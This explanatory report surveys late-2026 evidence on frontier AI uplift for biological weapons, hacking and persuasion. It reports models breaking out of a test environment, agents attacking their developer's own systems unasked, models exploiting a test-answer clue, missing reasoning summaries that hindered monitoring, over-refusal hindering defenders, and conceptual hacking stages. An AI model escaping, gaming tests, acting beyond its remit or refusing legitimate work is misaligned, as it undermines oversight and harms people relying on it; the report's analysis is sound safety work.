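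Karnofsky suggested in December 2024 that AI would probably become capable of AI research before research in other fields, such as robotics. He reasoned that developers were especially likely to train for it, that its experiments gave relatively fast results, and that it needed little physical presence. Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 is consistent with his suggestion, but the companies have no matching threshold for robotics research, so the comparison is incomplete. It is also less clear from his reasons that AI research would come before mathematics, which needs no laboratory either and where a computer can check a proof.

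*AI 2027* set out a fuller order in which capabilities might arrive. In the scenario, the leading company's model of late 2025 is good at many things but great at AI research. It is also good at hacking and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. In early 2026 it still struggles with simple long tasks, such as beating video games it hasn't played before. The company first finds in January 2027 that a successor might be able to escape and survive on its own.

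The AI 2027 scenario was right that AI would become able to help with weapons and hacking at around the same time, but it overestimated how quickly AI would get better at AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's own authors, judged the weapons prediction to be on track. It found that AI was already very good at helping people hack but left open how well AI could hack alone, a question that OpenAI's September 2026 rating of Astra has since largely answered. It also found that AI was helping a lot with programming but less with other parts of AI research, so the ability to do AI research, which the scenario put first, was behind schedule.

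Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, and they considered their forecast of automated coding in early 2026 very accurate. The danger of escape partly arrived early, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment but did not go on to survive independently.

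In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before bioterrorism. His reasons were that AI was improving quickly at programming, hacking needed no laboratory supplies, and there were more hackers than would-be terrorists. Companies took precautions against weapons before hacking, but hacking was the first of the two dangers that a developer demonstrated.

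*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the largest set of forecasts, a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion to High by the end of 2025, and a 30% chance that it would do so for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a separate set of public forecasts, had a wider gap, at 52% and 25%, but only about ten forecasters answered each question.

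AI help with weapons reached the High level in OpenAI's framework in July 2025, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework before anyone could test the forecast about it. The 421 respondents also underestimated hacking. They expected the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, to reach 62%, and it reached 82%. They overestimated programming, predicting a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified when the actual best was about 81%. A forecaster who relied only on commercial demand would have expected the programming score, rather than the hacking score, to beat predictions.

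Epoch AI examined respondents' reasons. Many doubted that a model could develop a truly new biological or chemical threat. They seem to have been right about that, but they underestimated how much a model could help non-experts. Alexander's argument about laboratory supplies has a similar weakness, because a model can do harm by advising someone who already has the supplies.

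## How much does AI help people make biological and chemical weapons?

How much AI's advice helps depends on who receives it and what they are trying to make. By late 2026, leading models answered questions about laboratory biology better than most specialists. The evidence that AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work was much weaker, and the main trial used models from mid-2025. AI greatly sped up trained scientists' planning, but companies judged that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon.

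### Known weapons and new ones

AI might help novices make known weapons, which would increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. It might also help experts design new weapons, which would make the worst possible attack more destructive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats these as separate threats.

Novices and experts also face different obstacles. OpenAI believes that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn on the job and rarely write down). It believes that the important obstacles for experts include coming up with ideas and designing new pathogens.

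Different kinds of help arrive at different times. Models learned to answer questions first because they could draw on published text. Guiding laboratory work is harder because a beginner has to describe the problem, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand. Designing something new means predicting results that nobody has published, so a model can't recall them.

Most of the evidence concerns biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it also uses the results to rate chemical ability.

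### Answering questions

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI uses a version with 322 questions, in which virologists describe a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image. To get a question right, test-takers must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and about a fifth scored above 31%. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% when SecureBio tested it before release, not counting questions it refused to answer. This was the highest score SecureBio had seen.

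METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, well before Astra, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Progress on some tests has since stalled. Astra scored 65.9% on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, compared with 66.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another biology test, Astra scored six points lower than Sol.

OpenAI runs the virology test and three others to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known threat. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on what the model might know.

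| Test | Questions | Threshold, based on experts' scores | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Its result on unpublished procedures is more impressive. Scientists wrote these questions from procedures they had used themselves, and the answers were not online, so Astra could not have memorised them. OpenAI is considering retiring both tests because models may be approaching the highest scores the tests can usefully measure.

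A person using a model may not get the full benefit of its knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on computer-based tasks, with or without AI. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

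### Planning an attack

Writing a plan is a more realistic test than answering a set of questions, because the planner has to fit many steps together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest planning studies, which Amazon ran with 527 non-experts. Most had taken at least one relevant university course but had not completed a degree in the field. They planned fictional chemical, biological or radiological attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, or the smuggling of nuclear material.

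Some participants used only the internet, and others used an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

Amazon counted the model's help as material only if it was statistically significant and raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale. The improvement also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the model's help with radiological plans met this standard. The model improved some operational parts of the revised chemical plans but not their science, and it helped least with biology.

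The experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. Good instruction therefore didn't reliably lead to a better plan than an internet search. The most sceptical group of graders estimated, on average, a 2.6% chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties.

Amazon's standard was strict enough to miss some real help, and the study covered only one model. In the study that CSIS cites, AI clearly helped non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus, but Amazon's participants also had to plan how to get materials, use the weapon and avoid being caught. An earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, is more like Amazon's. It had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no significant benefit from the models of summer 2023, according to Gupta and colleagues.

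### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Active Site ran the trial, and most of the researchers worked there.

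The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Participants used a harmless virus. Staff provided safety training but did not teach the procedures, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

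Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Other results slightly favoured AI:

- In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
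- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range ran from 0.74, a moderate disadvantage, to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish.

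The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They may have expected outbreaks to increase less than laboratory success because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to release the pathogen.

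The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. But a real attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks and use newer models. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its precautionary High rating for Astra.

### Designing something new

OpenAI tests for its higher level, Critical, by having models predict the results of unpublished biological experiments. The experiments involve proteins and viruses that are not themselves weapons. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for three of its four current tests with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and used expert guidance for the fourth. Astra reached none of the thresholds.

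| What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered gene-therapy viruses assemble well | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well viruses enter cells | Combined score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve | Error, where lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not reported |

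Astra did little or no better than Sol on two of these tests. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for such tests is difficult. Designing reliable tests is also difficult. OpenAI is retiring an older test partly because some development versions of its model found a clue to the answers in a variable name in the test software.

Anthropic's tests show AI closer to the level of specialists. In one test, a model studies measurements of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, then predicts the properties of other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, compares the model's results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 90th percentile in prediction and their 75th percentile in design.

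The two companies' results differ partly because they set different standards. Anthropic compared its model with people who had two or three hours for the task, while OpenAI set fixed score thresholds that might indicate danger. On gene-therapy viruses, both companies' models beat a simple use of a freely available protein model. Anthropic counts this as notable, but OpenAI's threshold is more than twice the free model's score on OpenAI's version of the test.

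In June 2026, Anthropic also described an exercise testing whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three did not. With the help of Claude Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

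When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Both exercises involved defensive plans on paper, so they don't show that anyone could have made the plans work in a laboratory.

Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace the scarce experts needed for a new weapon, although it found the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. The models rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and failed to account for how errors build up over a long project. No expert who tested them rated their help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist. In biology, Mythos 5.1 received a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time.

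Saving experts time could still be dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new weapons. By June, it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams' work on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In August, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of the same model, could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. An expert team could therefore become considerably more dangerous before any model crosses Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic has responded by restricting access to the biological abilities of its strongest models.

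MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the decision depended on labour-intensive tests with people. These tests have few participants, and experts can disagree sharply. Two chemists compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored its help at zero.

Tests of general-purpose models also leave out much of what specialised biological AI can do. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature. An expert team could combine such a tool with a general-purpose model that helps with reading, planning and programming.

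### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The main reason to doubt that high test scores mean real danger is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A beginner can follow correct written instructions and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are unhealthy. Active Site's trial gives this objection some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe in words. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that AI was helping them.

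In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult laboratory work, but it is limited evidence about biology. Failed attempts to make weapons also attract less attention, so a successful case may make the work look easier than it is.

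Active Site's trial also offers some support for Brent and McKelvey. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. The AI group struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid those errors even if users' manual skills stayed the same. The trial is therefore weak evidence that newer models would help beginners as little as the ones tested.

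It also can't show how much AI helps trained people in the laboratory. They can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on chemistry, it found the model contributed more when the user had more expertise.

Some known cases of possible misuse involved trained people. Anthropic (2026) described harmful activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases could have supported biological weapons development, according to Bettelheim and Owens. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Such experiments can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic said the users' intent was hard to determine. It did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat, but warned that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". None of the biological cases involved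 its Fable or Mythos models.

In a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would help less skilled people and states develop such weapons. The laboratory evidence so far shows only a small and uncertain benefit for beginners.

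## How well can AI break into computer systems?

By November 2026, the best AI models could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. There was weaker evidence that they could carry out a whole operation against a well-defended organisation. Software makers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so better hacking ability does not automatically favour attackers.

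### The stages of an attack

An attacker usually starts by finding a flaw, a mistake in a program that makes it behave in ways its makers did not intend. The attacker then writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as reading private data. One exploit is often not enough, because well-designed software has several layers of protection. Browsers, for example, run web pages inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the page's code away from the rest of the computer. The attacker may have to join several exploits into a chain to get through each layer. The last stage is the operation itself, which includes choosing a target, getting in, moving between machines, avoiding detection, and stealing or damaging something.

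AI systems were finding unknown flaws in real software by 2025, as DARPA's contest showed. They were also improving quickly at capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on these puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own set because the puzzles had become so easy that scores no longer distinguished between models.

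The ability to build exploits came next. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and build pieces of exploits, but OpenAI found that it couldn't attack a hardened target (one with extra protections against attack) from start to finish by itself. By September, Astra had built complete exploit chains against such targets.

The last stage can come earlier in this sequence. AI can help run operations against weakly protected organisations before it can break into a browser, because an attacker with a stolen password may not need an exploit.

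### Tests with known flaws

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, but no example of an attack. It earns credit for up to 16 steps towards full control of the program. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest level of reasoning OpenAI tested.

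The score may overstate how dependable Astra is. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any attempt gives it full control. A model that succeeded in 60% of independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

One task supports OpenAI's suspicion that Astra had seen some of the material before. The model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw in V8 and used that to take control. Exploiting old flaws is a real skill that criminals also use, but the task was meant to measure a different one.

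The 20 flaws in OpenAI's newer test all became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Astra could apply general methods it had learned, but it couldn't have memorised these flaws. So memory can't explain most of its large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, which it achieved with much less text.

SRE-Bench uses 19 privately written programs so that models can't rely on memory. The model has to work out what each program does without seeing its source code, as an attacker would with most commercial software. The test has 262 versions of these programs. With four attempts at each, Astra fully solved 99.2%, while Sol solved 68.7% and produced about four times as much output.

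ExploitGym is harder. It has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. Models get no credit for partial progress, and a success counts only if the model used the intended flaw. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even the specialised model failed on about half of the flaws, though some may be impossible to exploit.

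### Trials against current software

A model that is given a known flaw doesn't have to find one. OpenAI's experts instead gave Astra widely used, hardened software and asked it to find its own way to break in.

The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they could not offer ideas, point it towards a promising part of the program or steer it away from a dead end. Astra had a goal, the source code, standard research tools and access to the web. It could also split the work among up to 64 subagents (AI agents working under its direction).

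In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

In the operating system trial, Astra gained full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement describes a chain of several flaws, while its system card says that Astra used one flaw to complete the attack.

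These are the strongest published results for the middle stages of an attack, but OpenAI chose the few targets itself and reported no success rate over repeated attempts. The browser attack worked only when the browser opened a particular file, so a real attacker would have to get someone to open it.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench covers more targets, with 22 challenges involving software similar to parts of the company's internal systems. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. Astra did best against programs that run untrusted code, succeeding against four of five. It also succeeded against five of the 14 programs that read files and one of the three gateways that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI says its security also relies on further layers of protection around this software.

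### Tests by outsiders

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran three sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra before its release. FrontierCyber, the most realistic set, has 226 challenges that use current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by predicted difficulty.

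| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

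The difficulty labels seem to be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for models. Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The Elite result is also based on only seven challenges, and a model with a 20% chance of solving each one would still fail all of them about a fifth of the time.

Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database program. The flaw would let someone with network access to a server run commands on it. Astra also broke into part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so an attacker would have needed a second exploit to take over a normal copy.

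Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw two on targets they described as hardened. The results may differ because the testers used different standards for "hardened", in which case OpenAI's Critical rating depends on somewhat easier targets than its wording suggests. Another possible reason is that OpenAI gave Astra more time and computing power for each target. If so, Irregular's results understate what a well-funded attacker could do with Astra.

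Astra was much better than Sol at finding flaws but no better at avoiding detection, and it failed about half of the evasion tests. These failures matter most in closely watched networks, where an intruder may get only one chance. But Astra completed nine of the ten long scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, which suggests it could run many operations where nobody is watching carefully.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had trouble seeing how the model Astra reached its results. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. The institute had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its hacking tests.

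### Finding flaws in bulk

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. A day earlier, the company's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described what its hacking model could do as part of an automated system. Groups of AI agents searched the Linux kernel for possible flaws, confirmed them, judged whether an attacker could use them and wrote fixes.

The system confirmed 1,724 flaws and produced working exploits for 948 of them. Each exploit would let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. An attacker on the internet would first need another way onto the machine.

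Most of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI got working exploits for only 166 flaws when it used GPT-5.6 Sol in the same system, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that at least ten of the newer model's techniques were previously unknown.

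The run cost $1.2 million, which *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. That figure averages the cost of a very large search, including the flaws the model couldn't exploit, so someone who wanted a single working exploit might pay much more or less. But a government or large criminal group with access to a comparable model could afford even the whole run.

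GPT-6 Cyber also helped researchers find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla's October advisory credits OpenAI for some of the flaws it lists. At the start of 2026, a Mozilla engineer described Firefox as one of the most hardened and closely examined programs in the world, but experts had evidently missed many serious flaws over the years.

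Anthropic also restricts access to its models that are best at hacking. It offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of major companies for defensive work, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. About a week later, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it planned to offer to a wider range of verified defenders. Anthropic's later Mythos models are harder to compare with Astra because Anthropic has no capability threshold for hacking.

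### Use by criminals and states

Criminals and governments began using AI models in cyberattacks before the models could break into hardened software. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. The group relied heavily on existing hacking tools, and the model made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Even so, AI was running most of a real operation about a year before Astra broke into a hardened browser.

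By August 2026, attackers were using AI much more, according to The Hacker News (2026). AI had made their attacks faster and let them attack more targets, but it had not led them to new or sophisticated techniques, in contrast to the new techniques in OpenAI's Linux research. One likely reason is that AI companies restrict access to their most capable hacking models. Another is that familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords, still work against many organisations. Public reports may also lag behind what attackers are doing, because careful intruders avoid notice and victims can't always tell whether AI was involved.

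Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026) that OpenAI's agents have also attacked real systems during tests, including the company's own, with no malicious user involved.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A model that finds a security flaw helps whoever acts on it first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have a limited time to prepare before attackers use advanced AI on a large scale. It proposes giving trusted defenders early access to the best models. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

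Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has the source code and can search it for flaws before release. A single fix can stop every attacker from using a flaw against anyone who installs the update. A large company can also easily afford a search on the scale of OpenAI's Linux run. OpenAI's *Daybreak* programme, which gives defenders access to the company's security models, offers $1 billion in credits to help pay for such work.

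After a flaw is found, defenders still have to check the report, agree on a fix and distribute it, and users have to install it. People reviewed OpenAI's Linux findings before the company sent them to the volunteers and companies who maintain the kernel. When it announced GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI said it had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. This is about a third of the number of working exploits, although OpenAI says maintainers are acting quickly. If AI finds flaws faster than people can deal with them, the number of known but unfixed flaws will grow.

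Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives a model the same information, and Astra turned it into working attacks. An attacker with a similar model could read each new fix and quickly attack anyone who had not yet installed it. Some flaws are public even before a fix is published. About a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI's model found were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

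Defenders therefore depend on having better models than attackers, at least for a while. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The general version of Astra has stronger safeguards than its predecessor. According to OpenAI, it refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with prompts designed to get around those safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but OpenAI also monitors accounts for signs of misuse.

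Refusals can hurt defenders too, since testing a company's own security involves many of the same steps as attacking it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. This helps the security companies and large firms that get access, but a small organisation may have neither access nor staff who know how to use it.

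The balance will probably differ between kinds of software. Browsers have well-funded makers and usually update themselves, so AI could leave them safer once their makers have fixed the flaws it finds. Factories and hospitals often run old equipment for years, sometimes without any updates, so they are likely to become easier targets. OpenAI counts attacks on industrial control systems among the catastrophic scenarios its safeguards must prevent.

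## How well can AI persuade and manipulate people?

By 2026, the best AI models could change people's political opinions in a short text conversation more than champion debaters could. They could also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. Most of the change in opinion faded within months, and the experiments did not test whether AI can talk people into acting seriously against their own interests.

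### Argument, manipulation and recruitment

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the person's ability to reason. A charity that explains what a donation pays for uses rational persuasion, while a seller who falsely claims that an offer ends tonight manipulates the buyer.

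Either persuasion or manipulation can get someone to act against their interests. For example, the victim of a romance scam sends money to a partner who doesn't exist, and an employee might be talked into handing over a password.

Researchers have measured persuasion in conversation best. Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative techniques, but could not fully separate their effect from that of ordinary arguments. Ethical rules stop researchers from causing participants real harm, so evidence on harmful recruitment comes mainly from crimes and covert operations.

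Argument and manipulation are often hard to tell apart. A model that supports its case with invented statistics appears to be arguing, but deliberately misrepresenting facts counts as manipulation. So studies of political persuasion have probably measured some of both.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

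The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group. In two comparisons, conversation with a model was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model.

The study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
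| Selecting the replies most likely to persuade, in openly available models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies in the same way, in leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive on average, but the trend was unreliable among models that companies had already trained further for their own products. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power based on the study's overall trend.

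The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist may therefore not need a leading company's model, and that company's thresholds and safeguards would not stop someone using a downloaded one.

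Tailoring messages to individuals had little effect, despite widespread fears about it. No method added more than one point. The models received each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests also their age, gender and political views.

Checkable claims mattered more, and each additional one was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

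### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders who had strong incentives to win. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical subject.

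| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, while its other leads are calculated from its average across three. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

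AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where a listener can't skim a long answer.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false.

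Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. One conversation can thus have a small lasting effect, but a campaign that relied on just one would lose most of its effect long before a distant election.

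### From opinion to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14,779 British adults would act after talking to an AI. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, using their own name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

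The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still increased signing by 16.2 percentage points. One experiment compared only 15 conditions and the other only eight, so a moderate relationship between opinion and action could still exist.

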